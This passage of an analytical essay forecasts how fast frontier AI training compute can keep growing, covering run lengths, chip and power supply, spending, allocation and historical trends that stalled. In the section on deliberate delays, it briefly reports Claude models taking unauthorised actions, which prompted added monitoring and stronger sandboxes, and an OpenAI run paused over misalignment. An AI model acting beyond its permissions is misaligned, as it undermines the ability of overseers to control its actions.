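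The date depends mostly on algorithms, which account for nearly four-fifths of g. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls estimates of software progress very uncertain and says the rate could be tenfold a year or more. At tenfold, the longest useful run would be 4.6 months, and the training-time trend would have passed that length in mid-2025. At twofold, it would be 12 months, which the trend reaches around May 2028. Epoch AI's earlier *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* capped runs at one year and estimated that growth would end in March 2029.

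The limit applies to the value of a run, not to its size in FLOP. A developer seeking only the most FLOP would ignore algorithmic progress and could train for 1/0.30, or 3.3 years. The peak is also quite flat. A 13-month run gets 91% of the maximum value, and a 4.3-month run gets 82%. Extending a run from 4.3 to 8.6 months doubles the FLOP but adds only about 21% to the value, so even a modest commercial loss from releasing late would be enough to keep runs well short of the limit.

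Developers don't seem to choose run lengths this way. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* compared the model with 95 past runs. The average run used chips that were about two and a half years out of date, and longer runs did not use worse hardware than shorter ones, although the model implies they should. According to the post, a company can also use its chips for other work once a run ends, which makes it less wasteful to buy them late. Still, the longest run in the data lasted six months, within all but the strictest of the model's limits.

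An Epoch AI researcher replied that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by waiting, but still expected a limit of roughly a year to hold. That seems reasonable, since competitors with newer methods would overtake a two-year run even if no one had calculated the limit. But if developers mostly decide this way, the limit is a poor guide to exactly when runs will stop getting longer.

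If growth in training compute falls from 5-fold to 3.6-fold a year when runs stop getting longer, the doubling time lengthens from 5.2 months to 6.5. If that happened in May 2027, the largest run at the end of 2030 would be 3.4 times smaller than the fitted line implies. To stay on the line, developers would need clusters whose total speed grew 5-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

### Chip supply

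Analysts usually measure chip supply in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match the combined peak speed of a mixed set of chips. Epoch AI estimates that, by this measure, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI notes that they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive in volume.

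If chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the largest cluster can't keep growing 3.6-fold a year forever, because it would take an ever larger share of the world's chips. That share was still small at the end of 2025, when the largest data centre had the computing power of 470,000 H100s, or 2.3% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates had been sold by then. A developer's computing power can also grow faster than the world's stock for a while. OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

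In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* gave a central estimate of 26% for the share of all AI chips that a single training run could get. By a rough calculation, the largest cluster would reach that share in late 2032 if clusters grow 3.6-fold a year and the world supply of AI chips grows 2.5-fold. If runs stop getting longer in May 2027 and developers compensate entirely by using more chips, it would reach that share in early 2030.

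Whether supply can keep growing 2.5 times a year depends on several stages of manufacturing. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, prints the processors on silicon wafers, then joins them to stacks of high-bandwidth memory in a step called advanced packaging. The 2024 study identified packaging and memory as the bottlenecks. TSMC planned to increase its packaging capacity from about 14,500 wafers a month to 34,000 during 2024, and memory makers were expanding largely by converting production lines for ordinary memory. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in March 2026 that packaging and memory also limited AI chip production in 2025, while the supply of processors did not.

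Processors were plentiful because AI used little of the industry's capacity. The two million H100s expected in 2024 needed about 5% of TSMC's production on the relevant manufacturing process. Nvidia could in principle have increased its output on that process twentyfold without a new factory, by outbidding phone and computer makers. If the number of chips grew by 70% a year, they would use all of that capacity in five to six years, around 2030.

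After that, growth would depend on new factories, and the study projected that production of the most advanced wafers would grow by only 5 to 20% a year. With new chips getting 44% faster each year, total computing power would grow by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7 a year. TSMC could invest more and build faster, but it can shift existing capacity only once. Second Thoughts uses the same reasoning to explain the rapid growth after ChatGPT.

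### Data centres and electricity

The largest data centres have grown faster than chip sales. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year, since xAI's Colossus 1 opened in August 2024. The fit has only ten data points. When Epoch AI simulated errors in the size and opening date of each site, the growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had found a longer doubling time of nine months for leading clusters.

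These figures provide a check on the fitted trend without relying on estimates of any model's training compute. If each year the largest cluster grows 3.3 times and training runs get 1.4 times longer, training compute grows 4.6 times a year, within Epoch AI's interval of 4 to 6. If run lengths stay constant, training compute grows 3.3 times a year.

Electrical power at the largest site has grown more slowly than computing power, doubling every ten months, or 2.3 times a year, by Epoch AI's count. Computing power per watt has therefore grown about 1.4 times a year, which matches the 40% yearly improvement in the energy efficiency of AI hardware in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. In November 2026 the largest site by electrical power was New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The city of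 San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The largest site by computing power was Colossus 2 in Memphis, which draws slightly less electricity but has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s.

Builders take about two years to get a data center from the start of construction to one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), according to Epoch AI's tracking of satellite images, permits and company disclosures. That is faster than the electricity grid usually allows. New American power plants have recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection, and a new transmission line takes about ten. Some builders avoid the wait by generating their own power. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* describes how Colossus 1 used mobile generators because the local grid couldn't supply enough power.

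Construction times also give forecasters advance notice of pauses and recoveries that a fitted trend alone doesn't show, because a gigawatt site that will open in 2028 is usually already visible in satellite images in 2026. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Its fitted trend implies that the largest site will have about 3.9 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2027, more than two and a half times what Colossus 2 has now. Epoch AI expected growth to return close to the trend around the end of 2027, when two sites of about 3.5 million and 3.7 million H100-equivalents are due.

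Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a reason to expect slower growth later. In the past, developers could rent the chips they needed. Further growth requires new data centres and chip factories, and companies are likely to expand about tenfold at a time, checking that each step pays off before they commit to the next. If each tenfold step began only after the last one finished, a lead time of one year would allow compute to grow 10 times a year, two years would allow 3.2 times, and three years 2.2 times. Companies overlap their projects, so real growth can be faster, but longer lead times still slow it down.

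### Epoch AI's study of the limits to 2030

In the 2024 study, Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. Starting from runs of about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, six years of growth at that rate would lead to runs of about 2 × 10^29. For each of four constraints, Epoch AI estimated the supply in 2030, the share that one developer could put into one run, and the resulting FLOP for a run of two to nine months. It gave every input a low, middle and high value and ran simulations using values drawn from these ranges. It also linked related inputs, so that runs tended to be longer in simulations where power was scarce.

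| Constraint | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across linked US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | n/a | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

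Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first limit on scaling, followed by chips. It did not try to determine whether anyone would pay for such a run.

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP over 72 days, using 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times more energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to save another factor of 2, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. Power depends on training time, so the same compute would need about 17 gigawatts if runs stayed at 72 days.

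Epoch AI based its estimate of power supply on forecasts from electricity companies and independent analysts. It expected American data centres to grow from about 40 gigawatts of capacity to 90, with 60 going to ordinary computing and 30 to AI. A single training run might get 26% of the AI share, or about 8 gigawatts.

By late 2026 these power estimates looked too cautious. The largest campus had passed the bottom of the range for 2030. If the power capacity of the largest campus keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach 5 gigawatts, the top of the range, in autumn 2028. AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute have since forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. According to the 2024 study, a single campus was unlikely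 to exceed 10 gigawatts, so developers would probably have to train one model across several distant sites to reach the upper half of that forecast. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra across more than one data centre, but the practice is still uncommon.

Chip supply has grown about as fast as the study's more optimistic assumptions implied. Epoch AI expected the number of chips produced to rise by 30 to 100% a year and each new chip to be 44% faster, which together imply growth of 1.9 to 2.9 times a year. Actual growth has been 2.5 times a year. The study estimated that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would require a world supply of about 100 million H100-equivalents. If the cumulative total sold also grows 2.5 times a year from its level at the end of 2025, it will reach 100 million in autumn 2027.

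The data limit is the least certain and may be tighter than the study suggests. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text. If a developer trains on D tokens and uses r tokens per parameter, the model has D/r parameters, and the 6 × N × D rule gives

C = 6 × D² / r.

The whole web has enough text for a training run of about 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio assumed in the study, but only 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP at 60, the ratio in Nesov's revised estimate for Claude models. If the compute of the largest run grew fivefold each year from Grok 4, it would reach the lower limit at the end of 2027 and the higher one in the second half of 2028. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that natural text will run out around 2029.

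Developers can get around this limit by training on the same text more than once, adding images and video, or generating synthetic data. Synthetic data would roughly double the compute needed for a given result, by the study's guess. Reinforcement learning doesn't need new web text. A shortage of text would therefore change how developers use training compute, but might not reduce the total.

Latency, the time that signals take to pass between chips and through a model's layers, is a more distant constraint. A model has to finish one batch of text and update its parameters before it starts on the next, and adding chips cannot reduce the time per batch below a minimum. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns in each step. Even the low estimate of the largest training run that latency would allow is 15 times the size of the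 run that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030.

The study tested slower growth than the current rate, though people sometimes cite it as showing that the current rate can last until 2030. It judged a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP feasible, and reaching that size from Grok 4 by the end of 2030 takes growth of only about 3 times a year. At 5 times a year, the largest run would reach that size in spring 2029 and 3.5 × 10^30 FLOP by the end of 2030, which is 17 times the size the study judged feasible and exceeds its upper limit for power. Supply has since exceeded some of the study's assumptions, so the faster growth may be possible, but the study doesn't support it.

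### When growth is likely to slow

The breakdown suggests that 2027 is the first year in which a slowdown is likely. Epoch AI's central estimate is that runs will reach their longest useful length in May, and it doesn't expect a much larger site until the second half of the year. It also thinks the record for a single site is unlikely to grow faster than its current trend through 2028. If both forecasts hold and each run stays at one site, training compute will need some other source of growth to keep increasing 5 times a year, such as higher utilisation or a site that developers have not yet fully used. Without one, a forecaster should expect growth closer to 3.3 times a year, rather than the 5 times a year that the fitted line still gives for 2028.

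These dates still rely on extrapolation. The May 2027 estimate is the point where a fitted trend in training time meets a limit that depends on trends in algorithms and hardware. The date when a campus reaches 5 gigawatts assumes that two years of rapid construction will continue for another two. The breakdown lets forecasters check these assumptions separately. If runs released in 2027 still take three months, or if work stops at one of the largest sites, they can revise their estimates before any slowdown shows up in a fit to training compute.

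Current hardware also leaves considerable room for larger training runs. In 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 performs about 6 × 10^20 FLOP/s. At that rate it could repeat Grok 4's training in ten days, and in about 100 days it could complete the 5 × 10^27 FLOP run that the trend from Grok 4 implies for December 2026. If nobody has attempted a run that large, a lack of chips at a single site is unlikely to be the reason. Several companies, including Anthropic, share Colossus 2, and they also need computing power for experiments and for serving customers.

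## The economic drivers: spending, revenue and company decisions

A company with enough chips for a record training run still has to decide whether the run is worth its cost. Analysts can therefore split training compute a second way, into the money a company spends on a run and the computation each dollar buys.

### Spending and price-performance

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training runs is rising 3.5 times a year. Multiplying that by the 49% yearly improvement in chips' price-performance gives

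3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2,

which is close to the fitted growth of 5 times a year. The match is looser than it looks, because the rates cover different periods. The compute trend starts in 2020 and the price-performance trend in 2023, and Epoch AI gives no period for the growth in costs. It puts the historical improvement in chips' cost-effectiveness at only about 30% a year, which would lower the product to 4.6.

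Price-performance has also improved unevenly. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending. While it was flat, a run five times larger cost about five times as much. For developers who rent chips, price-performance can even fall for a while. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, probably because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much capacity. At those prices, the same budget buys 23% less time on the same chips.

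If training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, a rough calculation puts the largest run of mid-2030 at nearly $370 billion, excluding staff and earlier experiments. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That works out at about $2 per H100-equivalent per hour. In 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, Grok 4's training would take about 350 million H100-hours, which would cost $700 million at that price. Five years of 3.5-fold annual growth would multiply that cost by 525.

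### Whether larger runs can pay for themselves

Companies might be able to finance bills like that if each run helped pay for the next. A larger run produces a better model, which brings in customers and investors, and their money pays for an even larger run. For spending to grow 3.5 times a year, each dollar spent on this year's largest run has to lead to $3.50 for next year's. The money can come from sales or investors, but investors will eventually want to see sales.

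The loop depends first on larger runs producing models that are improved enough to sell. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is the main warning that this can fail. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI seemed to consider the model worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, which IT之家 reports, suggests what went wrong. It compares each model's pretraining loss (lower is better) with its score (higher is better) on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

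| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5's larger pretraining run raised its score ten points above GPT-4o's. But o1 gained more than 15 points with almost no change in pretraining loss, because OpenAI had added a comparatively small amount of reinforcement learning. In early 2025, scaling up pretraining still improved models, but it was poor value compared with adding reinforcement learning.

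Customers also have to pay for the improvement, and in 2026 they did. Anthropic's annualised revenue (its current sales scaled up to a full year) grew tenfold in 2025, then rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. Epoch AI thinks the pace of early 2026 is almost certainly unsustainable, but revenue could grow much more slowly and still keep up with training costs. Even so, growth of 3.5 times a year from $45 billion would take revenue past $550 billion in May 2028 and to $1.9 trillion a year later. Anthropic would also have to achieve this while competing with cheaper models whose weights anyone can download.

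Compute spending has kept up with the trend so far. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic reportedly spent just over 40% as much as OpenAI in 2025, or between $6 billion and $7 billion. Its quarterly spending then reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. If it stayed at $6 billion a quarter for the rest of the year, the 2026 total would be $21 billion, about three times the 2025 figure. By the second quarter, Anthropic was spending roughly half its revenue on compute.

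Investors can cover the gap between revenue and costs for a while. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, the most in history according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). That would pay for more than three years of compute at the second-quarter rate. If spending quadrupled every year, the money would last about ten months from the listing, not counting revenue.

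The cloud companies also have to keep investing, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from firms such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These firms have been increasing their capital expenditure, the money they put into data centres and equipment, by about 70% a year. This spending already takes up most of their operating profits. If profits grow more slowly than 70% a year, the firms will soon have to borrow or sell shares to maintain that pace, and their investment will then depend on what lenders and shareholders expect AI to earn.

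The loop is a plausible cause of the growth in spending, and the 2026 figures fit it well. But those figures come from a boom, when sales, funding and compute all rose together, so they are little help in predicting how quickly companies would cut back if sales fell short of expectations. A developer might finish the data centres it had already contracted for, or rent them to someone else.

### A growing share of the world's compute

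Capital expenditure growth of 70% a year, combined with price-performance growth of 49% a year, gives growth of 2.5 times a year, which matches the growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips. OpenAI's own computing power has grown about 4 times a year, and Anthropic's probably faster, so the leading developers have been taking a larger share of the world's AI compute, which they cannot do for long.

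Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20 to 30% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how long chips sit between sale and installation. If the companies start with a share s₀, their compute grows by a factor of a each year and the world's by a factor of b, their share after t years is

s(t) = s₀ × (a/b)^t.

With s₀ = 0.25, a = 4 and b = 2.5, the share grows by a factor of 1.6 a year and reaches 100% after ln 4 / ln 1.6 = 2.9 years, in late 2028. The next table keeps the companies' growth at a factor of 4 a year and varies the other assumptions.

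| Share at end of 2025 | World growth per year | Years until half | Years until all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5× | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| 25% | 2.5× | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 30% | 2.5× | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| 25% | 3× | 2.4 | 4.8 |

The figure of 2.5 is for growth in sales, whereas the total stock of chips roughly tripled in 2025. But if sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, growth in the stock soon falls to nearly the same rate, and the date moves back by only two or three months. The world's stock would keep tripling each year only if sales grew faster. Sales can jump. The total computing power of the Google chips shipped by its supplier Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But that was one supplier in one quarter, and part of the gain came from a switch to more powerful chips.

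The companies will have to slow down well before they reach 100%, because Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and use much of it for their own models, advertising and recommendations. Half is a more realistic limit for the other three, and they would reach it in 2027 or 2028. OpenAI's plans already point to somewhat slower growth. It expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity will grow 2.5 times a year, compared with about 3 times a year from 2023 to 2025.

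Once the share stops rising, the companies' total compute can grow only as fast as the world's. For their compute to keep quadrupling every year, the world's would have to quadruple too, and spending would have to grow by a factor of 4 / 1.49, or 2.7, each year. Epoch AI suggests $1 trillion as a possible level of AI capital expenditure in 2027, which is almost 1% of gross world product. At that growth rate, spending would have to reach $19 trillion by 2030, between a sixth and a fifth of current gross world product. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

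A developer's largest training run could grow faster than its total compute for a time by taking a larger share of it. If a company raised that share from 10% of its chips to 50%, the run's compute would grow fivefold, equal to one year of growth on the present trend. The company could do this only once, and it would have little compute left for customers during the run.

### What a slowdown in spending would delay

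*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower compute growth might affect AI capabilities. It measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a software task takes a human when an AI system has a 50% chance of completing it. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, A. If a 1% increase in A × C always raises Y by γ%, then

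growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A),

where growth means the yearly change in the logarithm. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. Whitfill and colleagues borrow an equation from the economics of research,

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where E is the compute used for experiments, a larger β means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. Dividing by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. It can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run

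growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

If developers split their research compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, C and E grow at the same rate, and

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute.

Slower compute growth therefore slows AI progress both by making training runs smaller than they would otherwise be and by slowing progress in algorithms. If the leading companies' training compute grew by a factor of 2.5 a year instead of 4, its growth rate on a logarithmic scale would fall by a third, and the time horizon would double every 10.6 months instead of every 7.

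Whitfill and colleagues forecast compute from press reports of OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, assuming that computation per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. In this forecast, OpenAI's compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI systems would then complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the past trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If growth halved in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 would arrive a year late, and one due in 2032 would arrive four years late.

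The evidence for the model is thin. Compute and the time horizon both grew steadily over the same years, so we can't infer from their histories that one caused the other, just as steady growth in production makes it hard to isolate the effect of experience on solar prices. Whitfill and colleagues therefore also compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose algorithms were nearly the same across sizes. The logarithm of the time horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute over about four orders of magnitude, though it flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute. This supports a constant γ but doesn't test the claim that experiments drive algorithms.

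That claim looks more doubtful than it did in 2025. The main version of the model leaves out research labour, human or AI, and AI now does much of this work. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August. METR has estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?*. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If AI labour keeps expanding after compute growth slows, the delays will be shorter than the model implies, but they won't disappear, because AI systems also need compute to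 do research.

The delays are therefore illustrative. The spending projections are a more useful guide to compute itself, because a fitted line doesn't include information about a company's budget for 2029. Budgets can change, but OpenAI has good reasons to show investors an optimistic one, so the slowdown in growth it projects after 2028 is more telling.

### Other uses for the same chips

Companies can end the trend much sooner than that by using their chips for something else. At the start of 2025, OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips by You's estimate. A pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably about half the total for three months, which You said "would be pretty irresponsible". Transformer cites an estimate that 44% of OpenAI's compute goes to inference, the work of answering users. A run on that scale would have taken nearly all the rest,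 including the chips used for experiments.

OpenAI's capacity more than tripled during 2025, so the same run would have been far easier to fit in by the end of the year. But demand from users was rising too. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, demand for tokens appeared in May 2026 to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to generate them. The shortage raises the cost of training even for a company that already has the chips, because the company gives up the revenue those chips could have earned. A run that occupies 500,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days uses 1.2 billion chip-hours. At $2 an hour, those chip-hours are worth $2.4 billion, and a 30% rise in rental prices adds about $700 million.

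xAI chose to rent out its chips. It had trained Grok 4, the largest known run, yet in 2026 it agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than twice what Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025. The chips are as busy as before, and a count of the world's AI compute wouldn't register the deal, but xAI has fewer of them for its next model.

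Small shifts in how a developer allocates its compute can change the trend. Suppose a developer's total compute grows 4 times a year, but the share given to its largest run falls from 20% to 10% over two years. The compute used for that run then grows only 2.8 times a year. Outsiders would find this hard to foresee, because companies publish almost nothing about how they divide their compute. Anthropic has started to publish some of this information, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as a regular public measure. The company's first figures show that safety work took 6% of research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to Infobae.

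Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to match a given model by a factor of about 3.5 a year. A company that only wanted to keep up with its rivals could save the difference, but one that expected customers to pay for a better model would use it for more training, as the leading developers did until about 2024. Most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that Anthropic now often saves compute on the final training run and uses it elsewhere.

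### Deliberate delays and limits

In 2026 companies also began to pause training for safety reasons. Heath (2026) reported in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run in August while it studied what its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "various degrees of misalignment". After Claude models took unauthorised actions, Anthropic paused some of its training environments to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the sandboxes that isolate its models. It also moved pre-training researchers to security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive then argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for slowing the whole field.

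On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted more time to protect the model's weights, the learned parameters a thief would need to copy it, and to improve alignment, which is how closely the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research continues, and that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safeguards in January. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the decision. Money can't have been the obstacle either, since the company had raised $81.3 billion eleven days earlier.

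Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody else saw the original schedule or will see the run begin. It accepts that the company probably did postpone something, because its IPO prospectus had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement there carries legal risk. Independent evaluators inside the company could check such claims, but thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that the labs have not given evaluators all the promised access.

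A single delay of this length would barely show in the data. If compute grows 5 times a year, it grows by a factor of 1.2 in six weeks, which is far less than the error in most outside estimates of a model's compute. Anthropic might also make up the difference, because it can keep adding chips while it waits and start a larger run in January. Other developers can keep training too, and the trend covers the largest models from any company.

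Repeated delays, by contrast, lower the growth rate. If the compute used in the largest training run grows 5 times a year, it grows tenfold in 17.2 months. Suppose a developer trains a new generation each time it can increase compute tenfold, and has to pause before each one. A 60-day pause would lengthen the cycle to 19.1 months and lower growth to 4.2 times a year. A 90-day pause would lower growth to 3.9 times a year. Amodei wants a law that would make developers wait about that long before they use a much more capable model to improve its successor. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. These rules restrict research with the new model but don't forbid training, so the calculation gives roughly the largest effect they could have.

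The same proposal would let authorities stop a training run that failed to meet safety standards, which could halt growth at any level of compute. Amodei opposes a complete pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable, and no such law exists yet. A weaker limit might only shift compute from one kind of training to another. Kaplan warns that OpenAI's proposed cap on pretraining loss could push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Total training compute might then keep growing while pretraining runs stayed the same size. GPT-4.5 would also have reached the cap before o3, although o3 was more capable.

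## Exponential trends outside AI that stopped

Training compute could stop growing exponentially because of a physical limit, because of its cost, or because companies find other uses for their chips. Older trends have ended in similar ways. Processor clock speed hit a physical limit, American electricity demand slowed after prices rose, and world population ended up below a well-known forecast after people began having fewer children.

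### Processor clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second, usually given in gigahertz (GHz), or billions of steps per second. Chip makers move to a new generation of manufacturing every two to three years. Shekhar Borkar, an engineer at Intel, plotted the speeds of new processors up to the late 1990s and found that they had doubled with each generation.

The growth depended on a rule called Dennard scaling, after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. Suppose engineers shrink all of a transistor's dimensions to 0.7 times their former size and lower its voltage by the same factor. The transistor then switches in 0.7 times the time, so the clock can run 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as fast. The power it uses in switching is proportional to

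P = C × V² × f,

where C is its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt), V the voltage and f the clock speed. In one generation C falls to 0.7 of its old value and V² to 0.49, while f rises to 1.43, so P falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43 = 0.49. The transistor's area also falls to 0.49. A chip of the same size can therefore hold twice as many transistors and run them 43% faster without producing more heat.

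Actual clock speeds had doubled each generation, a much larger increase than 43%. Borkar attributes part of the difference to new designs that shortened each step by doing less work in it. Designers could not keep shortening the steps forever, and the extra speed made chips hotter. If f doubles each generation, the formula gives 1.4 times as much power per unit area after one generation and more than five times as much after five, even if the voltage keeps falling as the rule requires.

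In the early 2000s, Intel expected to ship processors running at 10 to 20 GHz by 2010, according to SBN's *Intel to describe functional blocks to enable 4.5- and 6-GHz processors*, but it fell far short. In October 2004 its fastest chip ran at 3.6 GHz, and Silicon Semiconductor's *Intel stops the clock race* (2004) reported that the company had abandoned plans for a 4 GHz Pentium. Intel turned to putting several processors, or cores, on one chip. A decade later it announced a chip with a base speed of 4.0 GHz, only marginally faster than a Pentium 4 from 2004, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling*. If clock speed had kept doubling every two to three years from 3.6 GHz, it would have reached 36 to 115 GHz by then.

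The trend failed because engineers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor that runs on a lower voltage also has to switch on at a lower voltage, which makes it leak more current when off. According to an ACM Queue article from when the Pentium 4 ran at 3.2 GHz, this leakage rises exponentially, and voltage cuts would have to slow or stop once it made up about half of a chip's power. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) puts the practical floor at about 1 volt. It adds that the insulating layer inside the transistor also leaks badly once it is less than seven atoms thick.

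At constant voltage, a new generation of chips leaves the power per transistor unchanged (0.7 × 1 × 1.43 = 1) but halves the transistor's area, so the heat per unit of area doubles. If designers also hold the clock speed constant, the heat per unit of area increases only to 1.4 times its previous level. In May 2004 Intel acknowledged that it had hit a "thermal wall", according to The New York Times' *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004).

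Transistor counts kept growing after clock speeds stalled, because that growth depended on making transistors smaller, not on making them switch faster. Until the early 2000s the two trends would have looked almost the same on a logarithmic chart, since transistor density also doubled with each generation, and a forecaster who judged by the fit alone would have trusted both equally. AI chips benefit from the growth in transistor counts. Nvidia's H100 runs at under 2 GHz, slower than the 2004 Pentium, but performs about half a million operations per clock cycle.

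In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, Intel's Gelsinger (2001) expected Moore's law to hold for another decade but warned that power would limit designs based on it. *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (The Register, February 2001) reported his warning that chips would be as hot as nuclear reactors by the end of the decade if designs did not change. One suggested remedy was multiple cores.

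Because Gelsinger knew the mechanism, he could tell which trend was in danger, which one would probably survive, and what might replace the failing one, but not when it would fail. Intel kept its plans for 10 to 20 GHz because its engineers were developing transistors that they hoped would use less power. The hope wasn't unreasonable, since chip makers had overcome supposed limits before.

### American electricity demand

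From the end of the Second World War to the early 1970s, American electricity use grew by about 7% a year, doubling every ten years. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter in a 1984 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, puts growth at 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972. Most utilities forecast demand by extending this trend, without considering prices or the wider economy. In 1972 they expected peak demand to grow by 7.7 to 9.9% a year until 1978, depending on the region.

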